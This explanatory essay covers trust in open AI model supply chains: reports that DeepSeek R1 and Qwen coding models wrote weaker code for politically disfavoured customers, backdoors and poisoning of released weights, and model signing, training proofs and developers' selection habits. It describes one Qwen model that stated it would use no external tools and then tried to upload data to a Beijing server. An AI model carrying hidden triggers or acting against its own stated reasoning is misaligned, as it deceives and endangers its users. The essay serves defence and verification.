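
If these figures come from the same experiment, the words "industrial control system" account for almost half of the increase. Each description produced 250 answers (50 tasks × 5 attempts), so adding Tibet to the description raised the number of vulnerable answers from 57 to 68. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in four.

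The broader result is probably stronger. The 121 descriptions fit a design with 12 general settings, each paired with 9 political endings (counting no ending as one), plus 13 named organisations. That would give 3,000 answers for Tibet across all settings, enough that even a 3-point difference would be hard to attribute to chance. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't give the averages or report how much the same words changed the code of the two Western models it used for comparison.

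The model may do worse work for any customer it has learned to associate with something bad. That would account for the Islamic State result, which is hard to explain as sabotage of Beijing's opponents. CrowdStrike offers a similar explanation and thinks it "unlikely" that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Researchers had already found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly elsewhere, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Political training could have had a similar side effect.

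Ordinary coding tools also write insecure code without any political trigger. The Hacker News (2025) describes a test in which Lovable, Base44 and Bolt produced a simple wiki with a serious security hole even when the prompt included the word "secure".

VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese rules, which implies intent, though CrowdStrike had considered intent unlikely. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest, since it sells security products for companies that use AI. DeepSeek does not appear to have responded publicly to the finding.

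The study also found that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. It sometimes planned a full answer in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". If DeepSeek trained the model to do this, the refusal fits the broad definition of a backdoor, with Falun Gong as the trigger. But the user can see a refusal and use another model. People who worry about state backdoors usually fear something the user can't see, such as a security hole in code that seems to work.

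### Two reports about Qwen

In October 2026, the AI company Hirundo reported a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, describes asking the model for the same application for an American defence contractor and for a Chinese one. The American version was 19% more likely to be hackable. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) gives the rates as 70% for the American version and 59% for the Chinese one, and notes that these figures do not in themselves prove intent.

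The strength of this evidence depends on the number of applications. Luck would produce a gap that large about one time in ten with 100 applications per customer, but almost never with 1,000.

Hirundo then changed the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gap disappeared. This supports the idea that political training and code quality are connected inside the model. It doesn't show whether the gap was deliberate or a side effect, because removing the political training would probably eliminate it in either case. Hirundo sells this kind of work and also publishes the altered model. Anyone who downloads the "Westernized" version has to trust Hirundo as well as Alibaba.

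Five days later, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that another Qwen model had tried to contact a server in Beijing. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for catching malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools, but then tried to upload a short placeholder text. Cohere's test environment blocked the attempt.

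Outside researchers suggested that Alibaba had trained the model in practice environments that routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, so the model had learned to save files there. That would plausibly explain why it sent placeholder text, which would be worthless to a spy. Cohere, a potential rival of Alibaba, said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. International Business Times UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment.

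The behaviour was rare, occurring in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week could have up to 100 attempts in that time. Even if the cause is innocent, the model could send a file with confidential data outside the organisation this way if the agent program running it has a network connection. Blocking unnecessary connections protects the user whatever the model's maker intended, and works equally well for an American model.

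### No confirmed case

By December 2026, no public evidence had confirmed that any state had planted a backdoor in released weights. This is somewhat reassuring, but how much depends on how likely such a backdoor is to be exposed. Suppose we start with a 5% chance that a state has done this at least once. The lack of a confirmed case lowers our estimate to about 1% if there was an 80% chance that someone would have exposed the backdoor by now, but only to about 4.5% if there was a 10% chance. The 10% figure seems closer to the truth, because detection methods miss many kinds of backdoor and the owners of Crypto AG stayed hidden for half a century.

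The closest precedent for planting a secret in published numbers is a 2006 standard from NIST, a US government agency. It included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for encryption. The method relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and the standard did not explain how they were chosen. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret key for predicting the output. Nobody could tell from the points alone whether anyone had such a key.

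Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 led many cryptographers to conclude that the National Security Agency (NSA) had planted the weakness. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its software. NIST, which now houses CAISI, withdrew the method in 2014, seven years after the first public warning.

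## What signatures and training records can prove

A checkable record might have settled the doubts about Dual_EC_DRBG much sooner. The cheapest record a model publisher can leave is a signature, which shows that the holder of a given identity approved exactly these files. Training records could prove more, but they are expensive and mostly still experimental.

### How signing works

Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and others developed a common signature format through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature covers all of a model's files and leaves the files themselves unchanged. Publishers can combine the format with Sigstore, a free service that issues short-lived certificates. Going by Sigstore's *Overview* and the account in Meiklejohn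 and colleagues, the process has six steps:

1. The publisher's signing program runs each file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number.
2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The program creates a private key for signing and a public key for checking signatures. The publisher logs in through a company such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that login. The certificate lasts about 10 minutes.
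4. The program signs the manifest with the private key, then discards the key.
5. Sigstore adds the hash, the signature and the certificate to a public log.
6. After downloading, the user's program hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. It also checks the signature, the certificate, the log entry and whether the certificate names the publisher the user expected.

A publisher can use a long-lived key or a company certificate instead, but then has to guard the key and warn everyone if somebody steals it.

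Entries stay in the log permanently, and anyone can check that a particular entry is there. Sigstore hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. To prove that the log contains an entry, Sigstore supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, so the proof is less than a kilobyte.

The log lets a company notice a false signature, but only if somebody at the company watches the log. It doesn't stop a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it, so Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* goes too far in claiming that monitoring prevents this.

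Signing takes very little time for most models. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 30 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B in 1.5 seconds on a powerful server. The 2.3 terabytes of Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing, because the files didn't fit in the server's memory.

### One changed byte

Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes a single bit. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. The remaining digits differ just as much.

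Suppose a laboratory signs a manifest that lists the hashes of a model's weights, configuration and tokenizer files. An attacker breaks into the hub and changes one byte of the weights. The downloader's program calculates a hash that doesn't match the manifest and rejects the model. The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but the laboratory's signature would no longer match it. He could sign the new manifest himself, but the certificate would name his account.

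An attacker's best option is to delete the signature. Almost all other models on the hub are unsigned, so only a downloader who knew that the laboratory signs all its models would be suspicious.

A signature check fails after any change to the signed file, harmful or harmless, so a publisher who corrects a typing error has to sign the file again.

### A valid signature from an impostor

The criminals behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it. They could have opened an e-mail account with a name like "open-oss-release", logged in to Sigstore and followed the same six steps. The files would have matched the manifest, the certificate would have been genuine, and the log would have contained the entry. The verification program asks the user which identity to expect, but verification would have succeeded for any user who copied that identity from the fake model card.

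The expected identity therefore has to come from somewhere the impostor doesn't control. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, a page on its website, gives the address that signed its Granite models up to version 4.2. For version 5.0 onwards, IBM uses certificates from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority, and lists the fingerprints that users should see. A user who doesn't check them may learn only that somebody with a DigiCert certificate signed the files, because DigiCert issues certificates to many other companies and IBM's verification command doesn't name IBM.

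Software can also record who signed earlier releases and automatically flag a change. *Security model and considerations*, from PyPI, the main index of Python packages, gives the example of a project whose releases have always come from "pypa/sampleproject" and suddenly come from "pypa/evil-sampleproject". This check would help against account-name reuse, since the new owner of a name can't sign with the old owner's identity. It also suits pseudonymous publishers, who can show, without saying who they are, that the same account signed three years of releases.

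None of this helps if a thief has the publisher's signing login. Sigstore's *Security model* states that its certificate authority accepts a valid login token as sufficient proof of identity. In the earlier hospital example, the thief had stolen a researcher's password for the hub, so the hospital could have detected the swapped weights if the laboratory signed with a separate account.

Making signing easier can remove that protection. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a trial in which Google's model hub, Kaggle, automatically signed each upload with the uploader's hub identity. A thief with the uploader's hub password would get a valid signature too. Uploads from a spoofed account would also show as signed, so visitors would still have to read the account name carefully, although OpenSSF says the system means "no more guessing whether a model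 came from 'Meta' or a spoofed account".

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The page's example is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, so by signing it NVIDIA vouches that it published these files, not that it trained the model. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental.

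Hugging Face also lets publishers use an older method, signing individual changes to a repository with their own long-lived keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the hub's models use it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) has the most detailed count and compares the hub with three software collections.

| Collection | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures among those | Policy |
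|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | 97.1% | 72.9% | Signing mandatory |
| Docker Hub (packaged programs) | 1.0% | 100% | Optional |
| PyPI (Python) | 0.2% | 48.4% | Optional, withdrawn in May 2023 |
| Hugging Face | 0.06% | 23.9% | Optional |

On Hugging Face, about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes were signed, and 296 of those had valid signatures. The researchers couldn't work out why the rest failed, because the hub doesn't publish its users' keys and its engineers declined to share them. Some publishers may not have uploaded their key to their account, which Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* says they must do to get the "verified" label.

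These figures are old and predate the OpenSSF format. There appears to be no public count of how many downloads are signed today or how many users check the signatures. Popular models account for far more downloads than the rest, so the share of downloads that are signed could be much higher than the share of models that are signed.

Publishers have several reasons not to sign their models. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), based on interviews with 17 security practitioners, found that integration problems, privacy concerns and organisational obstacles held back the use of Sigstore for ordinary software. Signing models takes further work because every fine-tune and compressed copy needs a new signature, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out.

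Publishers who sign their models also gain little while users ignore signatures. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), companies that run models on their servers still have to set up signature checks by hand. A hub can get nearly everyone to sign by requiring it, as Maven Central does, but more than a quarter of the signatures there were invalid, mostly because of expired or missing keys. Automatic signing can also increase the number of signatures without changing anyone's habits. In 2026, a team including Scott Ruoti of the University of Tennessee found that GitHub itself had added the signature to most signed changes on its platform.

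### Signed originals and unsigned copies

Many people who run models at home use a compressed copy, often made by a stranger, instead of the files that the original laboratory signed. The laboratory's signature doesn't cover that copy, and someone who adds a backdoor while making it can still sign it with a valid signature of their own.

A downloader could catch this by repeating the compression and comparing hashes, if the converter had published enough detail. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked the 200 most-downloaded repositories in the GGUF format, 198 of which contained weights. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly. The main gap was that GGUF has no field for the build environment, which includes the compiler, its settings and the type of processor.

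These details matter because computers round numbers. Some programs multiply and add in one step, rounding once, while others round after each operation. If we keep three digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.0088 with one rounding and 0.01 with two. During compression, a difference like that can change which value the program stores.

A file can sometimes be reproduced even when its record is missing, so the score of 0 out of 198 is less serious than it sounds. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files from four of the repositories. Using only the published details, they reproduced none of the files in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format. After working out the rounding setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe, they matched seven of the eight files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on every machine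 they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

Verifying compressed models could therefore become routine, as verifying software packages has for the Debian version of Linux, where independent rebuilds now match more than 96% of packages. But the method proves only that the converter was faithful to the original. Attackers can design full-precision weights that become harmful only when compressed, and an honest converter would then produce the harmful model.

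### Rerunning the training

Some publishers, such as the Olmo team, release their training code and data along with the weights. Outsiders can then search the data for a suspicious phrase, test the recipe and train their own version. Computing for that training would cost about $6,900 for Puro-2B and about $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1. Few downloaders would spend the larger amount to check a model.

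The label "open" doesn't always mean this is possible. IBM advertises Granite as a Class III Open Model under a Linux Foundation framework, but Class III is the lowest of three classes and doesn't require a company to release its training data or code.

Rounding also helps explain why a second training run won't give the same weights, even with everything published. Training adds up huge quantities of numbers on many chips at once, in an order that can vary from run to run, and the order affects the rounded total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Such differences affect every later step. Developers can force a fixed order, but that slows training, and a different type of chip may still round differently.

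A rerun therefore produces a similar model with a different hash, and nobody knows exactly how similar it should be. If the publisher secretly added a backdoor after following the published recipe, the rerun wouldn't contain it, but the two sets of weights would have differed even without the backdoor.

### Proofs of training

A trainer can reduce the work of checking by keeping a detailed record. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data used in between. A verifier repeats the training for some of these intervals, starting from the saved weights, and checks that the result is close to the next saved weights. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a related proposal from 2023, proof-of-training-data, which is meant to show that a particular dataset and training method produced the model.

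If the record has 10,000 intervals and the trainer faked 1% of them, a verifier who repeats 300 at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of repeating at least one fake. This check would cost 3% as much as the original training, or about $170,000 for DeepSeek-V3's final run. But if the trainer faked only one interval, the same check would catch it 3% of the time. One interval of DeepSeek-V3's training would contain about 1.5 billion tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 poisoned tokens that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor.

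Verifiers have to accept results that are merely close, which also helps forgers. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) showed how to construct a false record that passed the checks but took much less computing to make than honest training.

The verifier also has to see the training data, which many companies would refuse to allow. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, could in principle solve this. Researchers have built them for small models, but Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded in 2025 that nobody had made them practical for large ones.

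Under one proposal, a trainer publishes a short cryptographic commitment to a list of its training data and can later prove whether a particular document is on the list without revealing the rest. That could help in a copyright dispute, but the commitment alone doesn't prove that the trainer used the whole list and nothing else.

### Attestation from secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor hashes the program and data it receives, runs the program and signs a statement, called an attestation, with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. For a model, the attestation might read, in effect, "this program ran on this data and produced these weights". *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions several research systems of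 this kind, including AICert, which ties training settings and dataset hashes to the finished model.

Checking the statement takes seconds and doesn't require repeating the training. But the trainer needs suitable hardware for the whole job, which is difficult for a training run on thousands of chips and fairly easy for compressing a finished model on a single machine.

Users also have to trust the chipmaker and the chip's physical defences. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted secret signing keys from Intel and AMD machines with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a dishonest publisher has. Even a perfect chip would prove only which data went into training. If that data contained 250 poisoned documents, the attestation would be accurate and the model would still have a backdoor.

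### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its parent model, datasets and licence. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* likens it to a model card that software can read. Erfan and colleagues generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. They used a free tool that fills in the fields from the repository and scores the result out of 100.

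| Category | Maximum points | Average share filled in | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | Format version, serial number |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | Purpose, supplier |
| Basic component details | 20 | 82% | Name, version, licence |
| Model card | 30 | 20% | Datasets, limitations |
| External references | 10 | 68% | Source code, papers |

The average score was 54.3, after penalties for missing important fields. That overstates how much the publishers provided, because the tool itself fills in items like the serial number, and even the lowest score was 46.6. Nearly every model had text in the description field, but hardly any of those descriptions had real content.

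About 39% of these models listed a training dataset. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on the hub did, and that only 29.6% named a parent model. The dataset figures probably differ because Erfan and colleagues left out models that few people download.

The tool scores whether a field is filled in and doesn't check whether the content is true. The fake Privacy Filter had a copied model card, so it would probably have scored about as well as the original.

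A field that says "trained on Wikipedia" can rest on strong or weak evidence. If the publisher typed it, we have only the publisher's word. A signature on the bill shows who made the claim and that nobody has edited it since. Erfan and colleagues also describe AIBoMGen, a system that records dataset hashes automatically during training and signs the result. This prevents honest mistakes, but we still have to trust the publisher to run the software unaltered. The field is verified only when someone other than the publisher has checked it or hardware the publisher can't tamper with has recorded it.

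### Authentic and dishonest

Supporters of signing sometimes promise too much. Signing protects against a hub altering a model only if users verify the files and know which identity to expect, but *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says it removes this risk completely. The paper's claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures" is hard to believe, since a signature proves that a company released the faulty model. The paper also acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

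PyPI tells users that an attestation shows where a package came from but not whether they should trust it. Jia Tan signed the backdoored releases of XZ Utils with his own key, and the signatures were valid. An honest company can also sign something harmful. In 2020, attackers inserted a backdoor into a product while the American software company SolarWinds was building it, and SolarWinds then signed it and sent it to customers. An insider could likewise change a model's weights between training and publication, so CoSAI recommends signing the model as soon as training ends as well as at publication.

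CoSAI relies on accountability to deal with dishonest publishers. Users decide which identities to trust, and stop trusting one that has made a false claim. A signature makes this fairer and quicker, because the publisher can't easily blame the hub or deny having released the files. In the earlier formula for what a saboteur gains, a signature makes the loss of reputation, *R*, more likely to fall on the right party. That would deter IBM, but it would do little to deter a saboteur who signs with a new e-mail account, because he would lose only the account.

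## How developers choose models, and which signs of trust deserve weight

Researchers have asked developers how they decide whom to trust when they pick a pretrained model, and have also examined developers' code. Many developers say they care where a model came from, but there is little sign of it in their code.

### What developers say

Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 Hugging Face users for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), asking how they chose models, what information helped them and what went wrong. Almost all said popularity mattered, and one took a large number of downloads to mean that a model was a good starting point. The interviewees commonly chose models from big companies such as Google and Meta because they expected clean training data and easy fine-tuning.

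Those are reasons to expect a model to be useful, but they don't show that it is safe. Only three of the twelve participants mentioned security or privacy risks, while ten complained about missing information and nine about models that didn't perform as claimed. The researchers recruited from the people who had uploaded the most models, so casual users may choose differently.

A larger survey found much less interest in popularity. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face (producers) and 95 who use such models in GitHub projects (consumers).

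| Purpose | Answer | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model (rated "critical") | Model size | 51.2% | 40.3% |
| Choosing a model | Documentation | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Choosing a model | Named base model | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| Choosing a model | Download statistics | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| Choosing a model | Known organisation | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Choosing a model | Likes | 2.4% | 8.3% |
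| Verifying a base model | Hub labels and model card | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Verifying a base model | Academic papers | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| Verifying a base model | Organisation's reputation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Verifying a base model | Manual audit or inspection of weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

Few respondents said it was critical that a model come from a known organisation, yet nearly half of the producers relied on reputation to verify a base model. Both answers can be true, because someone who only considers models from Meta and Alibaba may choose between them by size and not think of the name as a deciding factor. People may also be reluctant to admit that a model's likes influence them.

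Respondents most commonly verified a base model by reading the hub's labels and the model card, which meant checking a publisher's claim against the publisher's own description.

About 7% of the invited producers and 5% of the invited consumers answered, and those who did probably care more about documentation than most. Even so, only about one in five put security vulnerabilities among their top three worries.

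### What developers do

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of these models named in the code of 5,040 GitHub projects. They then searched 1,156 non-test Python files for recurring patterns in how developers used the models. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from. Some developers switched on `trust_remote_code` in the same line that loaded the flagged model.

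One of the flagged models, lxyuan/distilbert-student, has more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 projects. The database flagged it because loading its pickle file could run code. Other people have made 24 fine-tunes of it, and only four of those have switched to safetensors.

A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. The most common one in the code is a test model from Hugging Face itself. Developers may also have looked into a publisher before writing any code, which would leave no trace in the files. A search for common patterns would miss rare checks too. The study is good evidence that few programs check a model's origin automatically, but weaker evidence that developers are careless.

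A poor choice can last a long time. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that projects changed their models in only 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed ordinary software libraries. The projects also tended to add models without removing old ones.

Companies may not know which models they depend on. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 401 projects that relied on pretrained models for core functions. More than half used several models, but only 21.2% of all the projects documented their models outside the code. If a publisher turned out to be an impostor, the owners of the other projects would have to search their code to find out whether they were affected.

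### What each sign costs to fake

A sign is useful if an honest publisher can provide it easily and a dishonest one can't. The table gives rough estimates of how hard each sign is to fake and shows which of the three earlier questions it helps answer: who published the model, whether these are the files they published, and whether what they published is sound.

| Sign | What it takes to fake | What it helps answer |
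|---|---|---|
| Verified organisation badge | A lookalike web domain, a paid plan and a reviewer's mistake, or a stolen account | Who |
| Link from the publisher's own website | Control of that website | Who; also the files, if the page gives an exact revision or hash |
| Named authors | Minutes to copy real names | Who, once an author confirms it |
| Technical paper | Nothing to link to somebody else's, days to write a false one | Who, if the paper links to the repository; soundness, slightly |
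| Release history | Years of useful work, or a bought or stolen account | Who, in the sense of the same publisher as before; soundness, slightly |
| Legal identity and jurisdiction | Nothing to copy a real company's details, perhaps a few hundred dollars to register a new one | Who, and which courts and governments have power over them |
| Response to reported faults | Months of helpful replies | Soundness, slightly |
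| Independent evaluation | Deceiving an evaluator, or inventing one | Soundness, for whatever the evaluator tested |
| Downloads | A simple script | None reliably |
| Likes | A few hundred fake accounts | None reliably |
| Trending place | Usually no more than fake likes and downloads | None reliably |

A link from a company's website to a model's repository is much better evidence of who published the model than a link from the repository to the website. Anyone can link from a model card to a famous company's website, as the makers of the fake Privacy Filter did, but an impostor would have to break into the company's website to add a link to the repository. A paper is likewise much better evidence if it names the repository than if the repository only names the paper.

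Several signs of trust can fail together. Someone who steals an organisation's login also gets its badge, release history and followers, so these three signs may amount to one piece of evidence. Confirmation from the company's website or an author's university e-mail address adds more evidence, because the thief would need a second login to fake it.

Hardly any of these signs help with the second question. Unless the publisher's website gives an exact revision or hash, the downloader needs a signature check to be confident about the files.

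A publisher's legal identity matters most when something goes wrong. A customer can sue a registered company in a country with working courts, but a licence for a free model often disclaims liability. Jurisdiction also helps show which government could secretly compel the publisher to act.

A publisher that fixes reported faults is at least paying attention. One participant in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* valued maintenance because "if you raise a bug, then someone will help you out". Another pointed out that a large model can keep a known training fault because its maker can't afford to train it again. In that case, a good response may be just to warn users on the model card.

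Independent evaluation is the best of these signs that a model is sound, provided that the evaluator is really independent and tested the same revision. A checkmark beside a score may not mean that anyone independent repeated the test. According to *Get a verified checkmark*, Evaluation Cards marks results as verified when they arrive through the organisation's own Hugging Face account, which confirms only who reported the score.

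Popularity deserves a little weight, since users of a genuinely popular model will probably notice obvious faults, though they may not look very closely. The 2023 study found that the ninth most downloaded model on Hugging Face, with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no model card.

### What the verified badge requires

In *Organization Verification*, an undated forum thread, a Hugging Face employee told a user whose organisation was awaiting verification that staff handled verification by hand. In the same thread, somebody from the company Jina AI complained that another person had registered the company's name and was using its logo. The employee explained that anyone can create an organisation under any name, and that the verification badge shows an organisation is who it claims to be. He suggested that Jina AI could register a slightly different name and ask for verification. A real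 company can therefore end up with a less obvious address because a stranger holds the one people would guess.

The badge requires a verified web domain as well as the paid plan, and the domain can also affect who gets into the organisation. Hugging Face lets an organisation set a domain name so that any user with a matching e-mail address can join, but it also offers verified organisations a setting that requires an administrator's approval. Without that setting, someone who broke into one employee's e-mail account could join a large company's organisation. According to the 2023 study, any member with write access could change every model in an organisation. However, a new member doesn't necessarily get that access.

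A missing badge is more suspicious for some publishers than for others. The 2023 study found that only 199 of 6,243 organisations, or 3.19%, had badges. Suppose a repository is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and fakes never have badges. If 3.19% of genuine publishers of this kind have badges, a missing badge lowers the chance that the repository is genuine from 50% to 49%. If the repository claims to belong to a large company, and 80% of such companies have badges, a missing badge lowers the chance to 17%.

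NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion but does not own it yet. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the deal in September and promised that the site would stay open to every model builder (*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). He mentioned possible improvements to safety and model evaluation but did not mention verifying organisations. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that the deal was still on course to close in the first half of 2027 (*Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

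Huang also describes NVIDIA as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face. After the purchase, NVIDIA would run the badges and the trending list on a site where its own models compete with everyone else's. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. NVIDIA might still treat rivals fairly, but its dual role is another reason to confirm a publisher's identity somewhere other than the hub.

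### Checking a model from a well-known firm

Suppose a small accountancy office wants a model to read invoices. It finds Tarnwick-AI/ledger-12b, which claims to be a 12-billion-parameter model from Tarnwick, an invented but well-known maker of accounting software. The page has a detailed card and 40,000 downloads, but no badge. The office could check it in this order:

1. The office finds Tarnwick's website without using any link on the model page, for example by copying the address from an old Tarnwick bill. The website announces the model and links to the company's GitHub account, but doesn't mention Hugging Face.
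2. The GitHub account has a "Verified" badge, which, according to GitHub's *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*, an organisation gets by verifying its web domain. The domain is Tarnwick's, and the installation instructions name Tarnwick-AI/ledger-12b. The office now has good evidence of who owns the account. If the instructions had named another account, it would have stopped here.
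3. The instructions also name an exact revision. Someone has replaced the weights on Hugging Face since then, so the office downloads the older revision and asks Tarnwick about the change through its website.
4. The files are in safetensors format and need no custom code. Twelve billion parameters at two bytes each should take up about 24 gigabytes, and they do. This doesn't prove that the files are genuine, but it rules out a fake with no model in it.
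5. The card names the base model, and the office finds an independent test of the same revision. It then runs 500 old invoices through the model on a computer with no network connection and compares the answers with its own records.

If the model makes no mistakes on the 500 invoices, its true error rate on similar invoices is probably below 0.6%. That result wouldn't rule out a backdoor that activates only when an invoice mentions a particular supplier. The office could reasonably let the model sort invoices for a bookkeeper to review, but it shouldn't let the model make payments.

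### Three less familiar publishers

If the model came from a small university group, the office shouldn't expect a badge or a polished model card. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, only 22% of producers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models, and nearly two-thirds said that time pressure often or always got in the way. A staff page on the university's website that links to the repository is better evidence, and the office can also e-mail one of the authors at a university address. These checks can establish who published the model about as firmly as in Tarnwick's case. The office would know less about whether the model is sound, because fewer people have probably used it, but the group may make up for some of this by publishing its data and training code.

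With an anonymous fine-tune of a known base model, the office can't find out who is responsible. It can check that the account has published under the same name for years, and use a lineage test to confirm the base model. It can also run the same invoices through both models and examine the answers that differ. None of this rules out a backdoor in the fine-tune. If the base model does the job nearly as well, the office should download that from its maker instead. If not, it could pay someone to fine-tune the base model on the office's invoices.

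An anonymous model that someone claims to have trained from scratch is the hardest to assess, because there is no known parent to compare it with. A lineage test might show that the claim is false, but if the test found no parent, the office would still have an unknown maker and an unexamined base model. Good test scores would justify experiments with invented invoices, but not much more until someone credible claims authorship or an outside team studies the model thoroughly.

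### How the use changes the evidence needed

The same doubt matters more when a model can do more damage. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being sabotaged. If sabotage would cost a hobbyist $200 to fix, the expected loss is $2. If the model runs an agent that could expose a company's systems and cause $5 million of damage, the expected loss is $50,000. A $2,000 check that halves the risk would cut the hobbyist's expected loss by $1 and the company's by $25,000, so only the company should pay for it.

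| Use | Evidence about the publisher | Evidence about the files | Evidence of soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby project on an isolated computer | None needed | Safe format, no custom code | A quick trial |
| Drafts that a person reviews | A publisher who answers questions, or a long-standing pseudonym | An exact revision | A named base model and tests on the user's own work |
| Decisions about customers or patients | A confirmed and legally accountable organisation | A revision or signature that the publisher confirms | Independent evaluation of that revision for the same purpose |
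| Agent with access to company systems | A confirmed and legally accountable organisation | A signature check before every update | Independent security tests, including hijacking |

A hobbyist can therefore reasonably use an anonymous model, and an office can use an anonymous fine-tune for drafts if it accepts some risk. For the last two uses, anonymity should normally rule a model out.

Even excellent evidence about the publisher isn't enough when the model runs as an agent. The company should also give the agent only the permissions it needs, block unnecessary network connections, and require a person to approve payments or deletions.

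### Honest newcomers

A serious objection to relying on known names is that it shuts out honest newcomers. A company that accepted models only from famous laboratories in 2024 would have turned away DeepSeek, which was founded a year earlier. Accepting only organisations with a badge would have excluded 97% of the organisations in the 2023 count. Users would lose good models, and the large companies would face less competition.

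A newcomer can be identifiable without being famous. A three-person company can link to the repository from its website, name its staff, sign its files and answer questions. It can also publish its training data and invite outsiders to test the model. Most of this takes an honest group little effort, and much of it would be difficult for an impostor. A patient saboteur could do all of it under a new identity, so developers should start by using a newcomer's models for low-risk tasks and move to more sensitive ones as people test the newcomer's work.

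Hugging Face could help small groups prove who they are by offering domain verification without a paid plan. It could also rank models partly on independent tests, so that small groups wouldn't need a large following for people to find their models.

Some unfairness would remain. An honest publisher with a good reason to use a pseudonym may wait years for a hospital or a bank to accept its work, or may never be accepted. But a hospital can't distinguish this publisher from an attacker who is willing to wait, and its patients would be harmed by a mistake.
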